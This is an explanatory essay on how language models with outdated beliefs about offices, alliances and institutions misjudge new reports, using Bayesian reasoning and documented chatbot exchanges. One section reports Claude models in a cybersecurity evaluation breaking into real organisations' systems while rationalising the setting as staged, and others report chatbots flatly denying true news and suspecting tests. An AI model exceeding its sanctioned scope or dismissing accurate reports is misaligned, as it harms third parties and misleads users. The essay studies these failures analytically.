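# Outdated beliefs about alliances, offices and institutions, and how language models use them to judge new reports

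## What it means for a belief about a relationship to go stale

Most of what a language model can tell a user about the world comes from text that its developer gathered before a certain date. In an invented example, a developer stops gathering text in January 2025, when Ana Ruiz is mayor of a town. Paul Meyer replaces her in May. That autumn, a resident asks the model to summarise a council notice about bin collections, signed by Mayor Paul Meyer. The model gets the bin days right but adds that the signature must be a mistake, since the mayor is Ana Ruiz.

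The notice is accurate, but the model has judged it using older beliefs about the town that are no longer true.

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, a training procedure processes an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, to improve the model's predictions. Parametric knowledge is what the model can later recall from those weights without being given a document. The training cutoff is the date after which the training text contains little or nothing. In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers to prompts, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. The weights then usually stay the same until the next release. Retraining is expensive, and adding new text to a finished model can damage its existing knowledge, as Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues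 (2025) point out in *LLMLagBench*.

Newer information can still reach the model through its input. An operator can put it in the system prompt, a block of instructions placed before the conversation. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) cites a report that the system prompt of Anthropic's Claude app named Donald Trump as the current US president and gave the inauguration date, January 2025, for a model whose knowledge ended in November 2024. This manual fix covers only one fact. Newer information can also come from retrieval, which means fetching documents, for example by web search, and adding them to the input. But something has to trigger the search, and Pęzik and colleagues warn that a model with a search tool may fail to identify questions whose answers depend on the date.

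Models are often used long after their knowledge cutoff. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page listed that model's release date as 1 September 2026, its knowledge cutoff as June 2026, and its retirement date as no earlier than September 2027. The same page still offered a cheaper model, Claude Haiku 4.5, whose reliable knowledge ended in February 2025.

### A fact with dates attached

"Belief" is shorthand here for the answer a model gives or assumes when nothing in its input settles the question. A relational belief concerns the relationship between two parties or the state of an institution. To say when such a belief has expired, we need a definition of the fact itself that includes time.

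Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, supply one. They treat a fact as a function of time: a sequence of holders, each with a start date and an end date. The period between the two is the fact's validity interval. The invented town, with one more change of mayor, looks like this:

| Mayor | From | Until |
|---|---|---|
| Ana Ruiz | 1 May 2021 | 1 May 2025 |
| Paul Meyer | 1 May 2025 | 10 March 2026 |
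| Grace Osei | 10 March 2026 | still in office |

We write a(f, t) for the correct answer to question f at time t, so a(mayor, June 2023) is Ruiz and a(mayor, June 2025) is Meyer. If τ is the model's training cutoff, the fact has drifted when a(f, τ) differs from a(f, now). In December 2026, a model with a cutoff of January 2025 answers "Ruiz" and a model with a cutoff of September 2025 answers "Meyer". Both beliefs are stale because they were true when people wrote the training text but are no longer true. Each answer would be correct if the question specified the right date.

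The definition compares only two moments, so it misses a change that is reversed between them. If Ruiz had won the office back in March 2026, the fact would not count as drifted, and the older model would name the right mayor by luck. But the model would still have no record of Meyer's ten months in office, and could label one of his notices a mistake.

### Offices, relationships and institutions

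Offices fit the definition most easily, because an office normally has one holder at a time. Elbadry and colleagues built their test set of 3,511 questions from four relations (head of government, head coach, chair and owner). They chose these partly because they change often and the public database Wikidata records the day of each change.

Two states may be allies or enemies, two firms may be partners, and one firm may own another. A state can have many allies at once, so the question has to name the pair ("are A and B allied?"), and each pair's status holds for its own interval of time. Unlike alliance, ownership also has a direction, so the question has to say which firm owns the other.

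The state of an institution covers its name, its powers and whether it exists. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tests language models on an unusually clear example, the reorganisation of Vietnam's administrative divisions. On 1 July 2025 the country went from 63 provinces to 34, abolished all 696 of its districts and replaced 10,035 communes and wards with 3,321. Thousands of beliefs became outdated that day, many of them about places where nothing visible had changed. For example, an address in Bến Nghé ward, District 1, Ho Chi Minh City became an address in Sài Gòn ward, Ho Chi Minh City.

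The facts above rest on decisions that people can reverse, unlike the boiling point of water at sea level, which no one can decide to change. Voters replace a mayor, a government leaves a pact, or a legislature merges two provinces. A capital city also rests on a decision, but moving one is so costly that it seldom happens. The risk that a belief has gone stale depends on how long the fact stays true compared with the time between the model's training cutoff and its use. Within eighteen months, about 37 of a hundred offices with staggered four-year terms reach the end of a term, while probably none of a hundred capitals moves.

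### Errors that look alike

A model can be wrong about a town's mayor for reasons other than staleness. If its training data included no text about the town, the belief is missing, and the model either answers that it doesn't know or guesses. A guess is often a confabulation, an answer that was never correct, whereas stale recall gives an answer that used to be correct. The two are equally fluent, but checking the answer against a list of past holders tells them apart. Elbadry and colleagues give examples of both from Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has a cutoff of September 2022. When asked who governed Pennsylvania in 2024, it named Wolf, the previous governor, instead of Shapiro. When asked who coaches the Croatian football club NK Lokomotiva in 2026, it named Bilić, who does not appear in the club's recorded list of coaches. The researchers also found that the two errors differ inside the model.

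A model can have both the old and the new fact in its weights and still answer from the old one by default, as some did with the Vietnamese reform. Phan and Nguyen probed 67 models and found that at least 20 had learned of the reform. Yet 14 of those 20 each gave the new province alone in at most 11% of their answers to plain questions about old addresses. Adding just a date from after the reform to the question raised that share, in the best case to 100%.

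A wrong belief about today's date is a separate fault. In the notation above, the model may have the whole function right but evaluate it at the wrong t. Suppose its training text ends in late April 2025, after Meyer's election and before the handover. The model can recall that Meyer takes office on 1 May, but it will still name Ruiz if it assumes that it is April. Telling it the date could correct that answer, but could not help the model with the January cutoff, which has not learned about Meyer. A model may also hold more than one belief about the date. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) distinguish the year a model states when asked from the year its choice of verb tense implies.

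### An alliance on paper and an office in dispute

Armenia belongs to the Collective Security Treaty Organization (CSTO), a Russian-led military alliance. The CSTO stripped Armenia of its voting rights on 11 November 2026 over unpaid dues, according to The Moscow Times' *CSTO Strips Armenia of Voting Rights* (2026). Armenia has not started to leave, as Шульга reported in *Вірменію позбавили права голосу в контрольованій Москвою ОДКБ* for Radio Svoboda, but it stopped paying in 2024, and its prime minister said in June 2026 that it did not intend to resume. Russia says Armenia remains a full member despite freezing its participation, according to PAN.am's *Russia accuses Armenia of shifting responsibility over CSTO decisions*.

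The belief that Armenia is a CSTO ally of Russia combines several facts that hold over different periods. Armenia is still a member, but it stopped paying dues in 2024 and its vote ended in November 2026. A model's belief that Armenia is a member is therefore correct, but an assumption that Armenia votes on CSTO decisions is stale. The definition still works if the relationship is narrow enough to have an end date, but "ally" in ordinary speech is usually too broad.

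The definition is also hard to apply to a disputed office. In January 2019 Juan Guaidó declared himself interim president of Venezuela, and the United States and dozens of other countries recognised him, while Nicolás Maduro kept control of the state. The intervals for the two men's tenures therefore overlap. Elbadry and colleagues assume that tenures do not overlap, and they leave out questions that fall in a gap between holders. That is reasonable for measurement, but it means their results do not cover contested or vacant offices. The problem can again be solved by splitting the fact. "Whom does the United States recognise?" and "who controls the ministries?" each have one answer at a time, and each answer can go stale separately. A model that gives one name without qualification omits the dispute, which is a different error from being out of date.

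### Where a model's knowledge of a subject actually ends

So far τ has been one date for the whole model, but one of the errors that Elbadry and colleagues list shows that this is too simple. Asked who owned the laptop maker Dynabook in 2020, Llama-2 named Toshiba, but the owner was Sharp. The owner had changed before the model's cutoff, so by the formula the fact had not drifted, yet the model's answer was already out of date at the cutoff.

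*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the cutoff a developer reports from the effective cutoff, which it defines for each resource as the date of the version that the model matches most closely. In the paper's example, a person takes tax advice from a model with a reported cutoff of 2023, but the model's version of the tax code dates from 2022.

Their method uses perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 10 means the model gave each actual next piece of text, on a geometric average, a one-in-ten chance. The researchers collected monthly versions of about 5,000 of the most heavily edited Wikipedia pages, from April 2016 to April 2023. They computed the model's perplexity on the opening of every version, discarded the extreme values and averaged the rest by month. The month with the lowest average is the model's effective cutoff for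 Wikipedia.

For models trained on the Pile, a text collection that includes a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times, the minimum fell in March 2020, as expected. For RedPajama, whose training data include a 2023 copy of Wikipedia, it fell in 2019. Cheng and colleagues then searched the training data and found that over 80% of RedPajama's Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023. New crawls of the web contain many old pages, and the software that removes duplicates misses copies that differ slightly. When developers removed the repeated Wikipedia copies from the Pile, the resulting model's effective cutoff moved earlier, which supports this explanation. Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025) adds that researchers could confirm such causes only because some developers, including Ai2, publish their training data.

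The mismatch appeared for pages that people keep rewriting, but not for New York Times articles, which pile up without replacing one another. Pages about offices and alliances are among those that people keep rewriting.

However, a model can recall events years more recent than the Wikipedia text it fits best. Van Adrichem and colleagues repeated the method on Llama 3.1-8B, which has a cutoff of December 2023, and found that its perplexity was lowest on Wikipedia text from May 2019. Pęzik and colleagues asked the instruction-tuned version about news events, and its performance held up until March 2023.

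The benchmark contains 1,713 questions about events from 2021 to 2025 that no one could have answered reliably in advance. An algorithm looks for dates when the average score shifts. The table compares these dates with the developer's date and the date the model gives when asked.

| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Measured break |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
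| Llama 3.1-8B | December 2023 | December 2023 | March 2023 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 |

Pęzik and colleagues suggest that double breaks like Claude Sonnet 4's reflect separate stages of training. That may be right, but at least eleven of the models they tested, from nine developers, show a break dated 19 or 26 February 2023. This close match points to a shared cause, perhaps common web data or a change in the difficulty of the questions. Refusals also make the breaks harder to interpret, because a model that has learned to decline questions about recent events scores the same as one that knows nothing about them.

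The knowledge dates that developers state can also be too early. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested models with multiple-choice questions on financial facts from each month up to September 2026. OpenAI gives GPT-5.6 Sol a knowledge date of 16 February 2026, but the model's accuracy did not fall to its floor until the questions about June. GPT-6 Astra's knowledge extended two months past its stated date. Paleka and colleagues call such dates a guideline and note that developers define them differently; some count only the pretraining text, not material from later stages. Anthropic publishes two dates. For Haiku 4.5, the reliable-knowledge date is February 2025, and Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists July 2025 as the end of the training text. Li and colleagues also put the model's floor at February 2025, though with a wide margin of error.

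A model's knowledge declines gradually before it ends. Claude Haiku 5.5 has a stated cutoff date of June 2026, and its accuracy reached its floor that month, but the decline began in October 2025. The timing also varied by subject, with accuracy reaching its floor in March 2026 for market prices and in June for news about industries. In the formula, τ therefore has to be the date at which the model's knowledge of the particular fact ends. Few pages mention the mayor of a small town, and fewer still are updated when the mayor changes, so τ for that fact could be well before the developer's published date.

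## True reports that models called false or fictional

The council notice in the invented town contradicted only one name in the model's memory. Between November 2025 and April 2026, users published real exchanges in which chatbots rejected much bigger news. Several of these exchanges show what information the model had at the time, so we can examine what went wrong.

### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

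Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025. Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025) reported that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had tried it a day earlier. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the model's pretraining data ran only through 2024, and it initially had no internet connection. When Karpathy told it that the year was 2025, it rejected this and accused him of trickery. It also repeatedly dismissed his attempts at proof, according to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*. Once it had access to live information, it accepted the date and apologised.

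The model was wrong about the date, not about an office or alliance. With search off, it could check Karpathy's statement only against what it had learned in training, and the only other evidence came from Karpathy himself. He did not control the search results, which may be why they settled the question.

The previous version had a milder form of the same fault. In April 2025 a user of Google's developer forum posted *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, which quotes the model's reasoning, the text it generates before its answer. While helping with a script, the model called dates in 2025 "far in the future" and attributed them to the clock on the user's machine. When the user asked about this, the model apologised for the mistake, then wrote in the same reply that 3 April 2025 was "only about a year from now".

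### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

US forces attacked Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. Hours later, the magazine Wired asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen," according to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, by Gary Marcus, quotes more of the reply, which attributed the user's confusion to sensational headlines and social media misinformation. Marcus reports that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake.

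Perplexity, an AI search service, replied that Maduro remained president "as of late 2025" and that claims to the contrary probably came from "misinformation or hypothetical scenarios". The statement about the presidency was correct for late 2025, but the reply wrongly used it to dismiss a report about January 2026.

Wired described such answers as expected from models with a knowledge cutoff, which was September 2024 for the version of ChatGPT it used. But even a model trained on text up to 2 January would have learned that Maduro was in office. Only a search could have supplied the news, and ChatGPT had a search tool. CJR reports that researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, and this time it searched and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the researchers conclude that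 the system was inconsistent about when it searched.

Searching costs money and slows the reply, so companies use automated routing to decide which questions need it. They do not disclose how the routing works. Perplexity told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and spent less computation on it. CJR argues that a company that advertises live search has sold a defective product if it does not search when asked a plain question about the news.

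Marcus offers another explanation. He tried ChatGPT a couple of hours after Wired's test, found the problem gone, and concluded that OpenAI had apparently patched it. A test in Republic World's *How AI Has Skewed Narrative of Venezuelan President Nicolas Maduro’s Capture* (2026), published on 5 January, suggests that any patch was narrow. The reporter put the same questions to four chatbots. Gemini, Grok and Perplexity confirmed the capture. ChatGPT drew on news articles for its first answer but presented the reports as speculative. When asked whether the action was legal, ChatGPT called the event fictitious and added that Donald Trump was not the sitting US president. A system that routes each question separately would explain both ChatGPT's differing answers and the Tow Center's result.

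The sentence about Trump also indicates how old the model's information was. Republic World says the training data ended in August 2025, but text up to that date would have included seven months of Trump's second term, so the answer fits the September 2024 cutoff better. Without a search, ChatGPT had to answer from memory, and it relied on outdated relational beliefs about two presidencies. Neither the missing search nor the outdated beliefs explain why the denials were confident, since a model without search could have answered that it had no information about recent events.

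### Who leads the Department of War?

In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (jefftk, 2026), Jeff Kaufman describes asking Gemini 3.0 Pro in February 2026 who leads the Department of War, the Trump administration's new name for the Department of Defense. The model searched, found accurate pages and correctly named Pete Hegseth. When Kaufman opened the reasoning behind the answer, he found the search results listed as red flags because they carried dates in 2026 and mentioned a second Trump term with JD Vance as vice president, followed by the comment "That screams alternate reality or satire to me."

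The doubt came from the model's beliefs about the date and about who governs the United States, not from a missing search, since the right documents were in its input. The second belief is odd. If the training data ran through 2024, they covered Trump's election victory that November and his choice of Vance as running mate, and a model with that knowledge should expect a second Trump term in 2026. Yet in reply to another of Kaufman's questions, the model's reasoning described "a counterfactual scenario where Trump wins".

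The model may default to a date before the election, which is consistent with Kaufman's impression that it is "convinced it's 2024". Or a few weeks of text about the result may have had little influence compared with years of text written before it. The excerpts fit both explanations. The first would be the same error as knowing about Meyer's election but assuming that it is still April.

Kaufman asked Gemini three more questions. When asked which language models were at the frontier, it treated search results about GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 as fictional projections. When asked about the vice president hosting an episode of *The Charlie Kirk Show* from the White House, it concluded that the results were "almost certainly simulated" and that it appeared to be taking a test. Its prompt included the correct date, 12 February 2026, which it treated as further evidence of a test.

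The third question was about the most surprising events of 2026 so far. Gemini's reasoning included the possibilities of a wrong system clock, a request for predictions and a fictional setting, and ended with a plan to write a "future forecast" framed as current news. Kaufman writes that Gemini nearly always reaches a reasonable answer, but uses much time and computation to get there. Even so, a plan like this could mean that a user who asks what has happened receives scheduled events or guesses written up as news. Kaufman quotes only the reasoning for this question, so it is unclear whether the answer contained any.

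### Two arguments with ChatGPT

The longest denials on record come from April 2026. *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot*, a post on the blog In That Howling Infinite, reproduces an exchange in which ChatGPT insisted that Maduro still governed Venezuela, more than three months after his capture. A month earlier, it had told the same blogger that Sanae Takaichi, in office since October 2025, was not Japan's prime minister.

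ChatGPT argued that the seizure of a head of state would dominate every front page, break diplomatic relations and bring emergency sessions of the United Nations. None of that had occurred, it wrote, so the capture had not either. This argument is sound for someone who has checked the news, but ChatGPT's replies cite no search, and any competent search in April would have found the coverage. ChatGPT had assumed that these events had not happened because they were missing from its training text.

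The blogger then listed organisations that had reported the capture, among them CNN, Al Jazeera, NPR and the Congressional Research Service. ChatGPT answered that the list did not match reality and suggested that it came from spoofed pages or from search results that an AI had pieced together. A list of names without articles or links is weak evidence, because anyone can type one, but ChatGPT's reply could have been checked against those sources.

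The same page reprints an essay by Abe Gurko, who was using ChatGPT to edit an article that mentioned New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani. ChatGPT identified the mayor as Eric Adams, although Mamdani had taken office on 1 January and Gurko was writing on 22 April. It accepted the correction after a long argument. Gurko then wrote up the episode and gave the result to ChatGPT, which again identified Adams as the mayor and warned against publishing for that reason.

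This is the clearest case of an outdated relational belief in the group, because one office changed hands once and the model gave the previous holder's name. The concession evidently did not change what the model used to assess the essay. The blogger saw something similar on 22 May, when ChatGPT first agreed that it should not have denied Mamdani's election so categorically, then wrote that it had overcorrected and had no evidence for reversing its position.

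### Sorting the responses

A model can flatly tell the user that a true report is false. It can also treat the report as fiction, or as material for a test, and answer on that assumption. Or it can doubt the report in its reasoning and still give the right answer.

| Exchange | In front of the model | Response | What did most of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3, the year, November 2025 | The user's statements and proofs | Flat denial | Date belief |
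| ChatGPT, Maduro, 3 January 2026 | The question alone | Flat denial | Missing search |
| ChatGPT, legality of the capture, January 2026 | The user's questions | Treatment as fiction | Relational belief, probably with no search |
| Gemini 3, Department of War, February 2026 | Accurate search results | Right answer after needless doubt | Date belief and relational belief |
| Gemini 3, events of 2026, February 2026 | The question and its own searches | Treatment as fiction, in the reasoning | Date belief |
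| ChatGPT, Maduro, April 2026 | A list of organisations | Flat denial | Relational belief, probably with no search |
| ChatGPT, New York's mayor, April 2026 | The user's statement and essay | Flat denial | Relational belief, probably with no search |

The sorting depends partly on what a user can see. Kaufman found the doubt about the Department of War only because he opened the reasoning, since the answer didn't show it. The reasoning of the chatbots that answered correctly in January may have contained similar doubts.

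### Caution about misinformation

ChatGPT and Perplexity both mentioned misinformation when they rejected the news about Maduro, and this kind of caution is useful. False images circulated after the capture. EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* traced some to Google's AI tools, at a time when the White House had confirmed the operation but released no official picture of Maduro in custody. In a test by NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard, popular chatbots mostly debunked false narratives from China, Iran and Russia, and were less likely than search engines to spread them uncritically, according to Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*. A model that accepted every dramatic claim from a user would presumably have done worse.

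In April, ChatGPT defended itself by writing that accepting an enormous claim without scrutiny would be a worse failure than caution. But scrutinizing a claim about current events means looking it up, and the replies contain no sign that ChatGPT did.

A model that is cautious about false claims can reject a true report because of an outdated belief. In *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) explains why Claude 4.6 still needed the statement in its prompt that Trump was president. The model had an early cutoff and had learned that Trump falsely claimed to have won the 2020 election, so a true report from 2025 resembled a well-known falsehood. Willison writes that without the statement, the model would deny that Trump was president.

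Anthropic dropped the sentence for Claude Opus 4.7, whose reliable knowledge runs to January 2026. Willison attributes the removal to that later date. If he is right, newer knowledge was enough to stop the denial, even though the training data presumably still covered the false claims of 2020. Caution would then explain the accusing tone of such answers and part of their confidence, while the outdated belief determined which reports the model rejected.

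### Suspicion of being tested

Developers and outside researchers often give models invented scenarios, so a model may have some reason to suspect that an unlikely story is part of an evaluation. Gemini suspected this in its reasoning about the vice president. However, its suspicion seems to follow from its belief about the date, because it took a correct date in 2026 as a sign of a test. A model that expected the year to be 2026 would have had one less reason to be suspicious.

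By contrast, Anthropic's prompts in some cybersecurity evaluations told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which the models had to find a hidden piece of information by breaking into fictional systems. A misconfiguration had left the internet reachable, and the models gained access to real organisations' systems. In one run, Claude Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet but rejected the idea, partly because the machines showed a 2026 date, which it took as proof that the setting was staged.

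In July Anthropic attributed the attacks mainly to the models' false belief that they were in a simulation. By September it had changed its mind. Its alignment assessment, which also covers a fourth incident, identifies two faults: biased reasoning and recklessness in pursuit of the task. In the assessment, Anthropic also expresses regret for inferring what the models believed from what they wrote.

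The assessment rests partly on experiments. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run on its own, the copies classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labelled evidence as real after about 1% of its actions. The researchers also replayed the moment when the model committed to its plan and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which it wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the exercise in roughly 45% of replays, about as often as before. It abandoned its original route only when given an unambiguous statement that it had reached the public internet.

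Outdated beliefs were therefore not the stated cause, although the models' excuses did include old beliefs about the date. In a later simulated test, a Claude model treated 2025 as the year "in reality" and dates in 2026 as signs of staging. The environment was in fact staged, but the model was wrong about the year. In one of the real incidents, another model raised the possibility that it was inside a "future-dated" replica of the world. Such arguments supported a conclusion that let the model continue its task. Gemini gained no comparable advantage from treating news about the vice president as simulated, so a bias towards finishing a task explains its doubts less well.

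Anthropic's warning about inferring belief from written reasoning applies to Gemini too. Kaufman's excerpts show which considerations Gemini wrote down, but not which of them changed its behaviour. To find out, someone would have to rerun his questions with the date removed, or with the same news under a 2024 date, and see whether Gemini still mentioned tests.

### Reports from the second half of 2026

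People published these exchanges because they were striking, and nobody counted the ordinary questions that the same models answered without trouble. Kaufman's report is a little more informative because the first question he thought of to demonstrate the problem did produce it, but he had already noticed it and chose his questions to elicit it.

Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, tested models more systematically. From February, its reporters put neutral questions about circulating claims to three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT, shortly before publishing each fact check and again afterwards. They recorded 39 major errors in five months. In most of these, unlike in the cases above, a model accepted something false, such as an invented image or a wrongly captioned video. Only about four were denials of something true. Since Full Fact mainly asked about false claims and does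 not give the total number of answers, these figures cannot show how often models reject true reports.

One of the four concerned who held an office. Grok had correctly answered that the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, had not banned Mamdani from the United Kingdom, but it attributed an invented quotation to Mamdani. After Full Fact published its article, Grok corrected the quotation but then claimed that Mamdani was not the mayor of New York. Grok had used new Full Fact articles in other answers, so it could evidently reach recent pages. A lack of search is therefore a less likely explanation for this error than it was for ChatGPT's in January.

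Google objected that Full Fact had tested outdated Gemini models through a channel for developers, and said that its website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. OpenAI also said that a developer channel does not reproduce the ordinary ChatGPT experience. Both objections are relevant to what a typical user would see, but companies that build their own products on these models also use the developer channels. None of the chats described here involved a model released in the second half of 2026, so the newest models may behave differently.

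At least one developer still takes precautions. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), dated 9 November, includes a notice that the company suspended access to two of its models in June because of US export controls and restored it on 1 July. The notice says these events came after the model's training cutoff and instructs the model to confirm them, adding that it "doesn't deny the suspension happened". Willison, who quoted the passage in August, reads it as a safeguard against wrong answers. The notice does not show that Claude Opus 5 had denied the suspension in testing. For anything later than the notice, the prompt tells the model to search for newer information when it can, a step that ChatGPT apparently skipped on 3 January.

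## How an old belief lowers the probability of a true report

In April, ChatGPT treated Maduro's presidency as settled and the blogger's list of news organisations as suspect. Four premises lead from an outdated relational belief to a denial of this kind:

1. The model has stored the relation as it stood at the training cutoff. This is false if the training text never covered the relation or already reported the change.
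2. The model treats the stored state as current. This is false if the model allows for the time since its cutoff, for example by answering that Ruiz was mayor in January 2025 and may have left since.
3. A report that contradicts the stored state therefore starts with a low plausibility prior, which is the probability that the model in effect gives a claim before it weighs the evidence. This is false if the model expected a change, perhaps because it knew that an election was due.
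4. The report's support is too weak to overcome the low prior, or the model explains the support away. This is false if the sources are strong enough, or if the model simply accepts whatever its input contains.

When all four hold, the model judges the true report to be probably false. A short calculation shows that this can happen even if the model judges the report's reliability correctly.

### One report, two priors

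Bayes' rule gives the probability that a claim is true after new evidence arrives. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The numbers that follow are illustrative, not measurements from a model.

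Suppose a report says that an alliance between two states has ended, and such a report is 50 times more likely to appear if the alliance has ended than if it hasn't. A model with a frozen prior assigns a 1% probability to the alliance having ended, no matter how long ago its training text stopped. Its prior odds are 1 to 99, and multiplying by 50 gives posterior odds of 50 to 99, or a probability of about 34%. The calculation follows Bayes' rule exactly, but the report still comes out more likely false than true.

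A better prior accounts for the time since the cutoff. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a relation which still holds will end. If the rate is a constant h per year, the probability that the relation has ended after t years is 1 − e^(−ht). With h = 0.25 and 18 months since the cutoff, this is about 31%. Starting from this prior, the same report raises the probability to about 96%.

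Real reports are usually more specific. One might say that a state has left the alliance and joined a particular rival bloc. If only a fifth of the possible changes match the report, the prior falls to about 6% and the posterior to about 77%. The posterior is probably too low, because a mistaken report could have named some other bloc. That makes this specific claim less likely to appear by mistake, so its likelihood ratio should be higher than 50.

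One possible reason for a prior as low as 1% is that a model's probabilities reflect what people usually write rather than how often things happen. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) found that language models do not reliably distinguish improbable events from impossible ones, and that they may rely on how typical an event is and how closely its words are related. Before January 2026, news stories repeatedly described Maduro as president, so a sentence about his successor would have looked atypical, whatever the real chance that he would lose office.

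### Several changes with one cause

A dramatic report often describes more than one change. Suppose a model gives each of two changes a probability of 1%. If they are independent, the probability of both is 1 in 10,000. If the second nearly always follows from the first, the probability of both is about 1 in 100. A report with a likelihood ratio of 50 would raise the first figure to about 0.5% and the second to about 34%.

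The Vietnamese reform shows how large this error can become. One decision renamed or abolished thousands of places, so a model that treated each new name as an independent unlikely event would assign an accurate list of addresses a probability near zero. Two of the red flags that Gemini listed in the Department of War case were also linked, since a second Trump term and Vance's vice-presidency both resulted from one election.

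Changes in alliances are also linked to other political changes. Leeds and Savun (2006), in *Premature Alliance Termination*, studied 304 alliances between pairs of states, formed between 1816 and 1989. An alliance was more likely to end early after a member's political system or international power changed, after the threat from outside fell, or after a member formed a new alliance elsewhere. A report that a government has fallen and its pact has collapsed is therefore more likely to be true than the product of the two separate probabilities would imply. But the link is far from certain. The Soviet government repudiated Russia's alliances in 1917, whereas the Russian government of 1991 undertook to keep the Soviet Union's agreements. The joint probability usually lies between that product and the probability that the government has fallen.

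ChatGPT made a related mistake when it counted each missing consequence of Maduro's capture as separate evidence that the capture had not happened. The consequences were all missing because its training text ended too early to include them, so together they were only one weak piece of evidence.

### Adding "this is a test or satire"

Besides judging whether a report is true or mistaken, a model may consider whether someone invented it as satire or to test the model. Invention seems more likely as a story grows stranger, because an invented story can contain any number of surprises.

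Suppose the model starts with a probability of 98% that the old state still holds and any contrary report is an ordinary mistake, 1% that the relation has changed, and 1% that the text is staged. Compared with an ordinary mistake, a genuine change makes the first reported change 50 times as likely, and staged text makes it 10 times as likely. The model treats each further change in the report as unrelated to the others, so it multiplies the weights for a genuine change and an ordinary mistake by 0.01 each time. It multiplies the weight for staged text by only 0.2, because it assumes that people who invent stories enjoy surprises. The last row instead uses a factor of 0.9 for a genuine change, because the later changes nearly always follow from the first.

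| Changes in the report | Ordinary mistake | Genuine change | Test or satire |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 62% | 32% | 6% |
| Two, treated as unrelated | 28% | 14% | 57% |
| Three, treated as unrelated | 2% | 1% | 96% |
| Three, treated as linked | under 0.1% | 99% | 1% |

The same three changes can therefore make a model nearly certain that a story is staged or nearly certain that it is true, depending on whether the model accounts for the connection between them.

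The factor of 0.2 is also too high. Someone inventing a story has thousands of surprises to choose from, so the chance of choosing this particular one is small, even though anyone could have made it up. With a factor of 0.001, the probability of a test or satire would fall below 1% when the second change appeared.

Some evidence should not count in favour of staging at all, such as the correct date that Gemini took as a sign of a test. A genuine exchange is almost certain to include a correct date, so a staged one cannot be much more likely to include one.

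### When doubt is the right response

A low prior is sometimes correct. The table below starts from the example of an alliance with a hazard rate of 0.25, an interval of 18 months and a likelihood ratio of 50, and changes one thing at a time. The numbers are again illustrative.

| What differs | Prior | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Only a week has passed | 0.5% | 19% |
| The relation is very stable, with a hazard rate of 0.001 | 0.15% | 7% |
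| The source is poor, with a likelihood ratio of 2 | 31% | 48% |

The first case is rare in practice, because months can pass between a model's training cutoff and its release, as they did with Claude Fable 5.1. The second case applies to things like capital cities, and a model should require strong evidence before accepting that one has moved.

A poor source is the most common good reason to doubt a report, but it does not justify denying it. Even a report with a likelihood ratio of 1, which provides no evidence either way, leaves the probability that the alliance has ended at 31%. The model would need evidence against the change to go lower, such as a reliable recent page that describes the alliance as intact. Without such evidence, the model should say that the alliance may have ended but that it cannot confirm this.

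The wording of a claim should affect the likelihood ratio only to the extent that it indicates how reliable the source is. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, gave 18 models false statements, such as that London is the capital of France, phrased in 19 ways. Appeals to authority were among the more persuasive phrasings, which is reasonable, but so were commands and sentences written as if for a child. Larger models and models trained to follow instructions tended to accept fewer of the statements. This resistance was an advantage because every statement in the test was false, but it would be a disadvantage when a user is right and the model's memory is out of date.

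### Estimating hazard rates from dated records

Given any list of office holders with start and end dates, dividing the number of endings by the total years on record gives a hazard rate. The invented town had two changes of mayor between May 2021 and December 2026, or about 0.36 a year. The total must include Grace Osei's unfinished term, because leaving it out would raise the estimate to 0.41. Two changes are too few for a reliable figure, so researchers pool data from many similar offices.

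*Introducing Archigos*, by Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza, describes a dataset of the people who effectively led 188 countries between 1875 and 2004. Their mean time in office was 1,523 days, or about 4.2 years. Dividing one by 4.2 gives about 0.24 exits a year, close to the illustrative rate.

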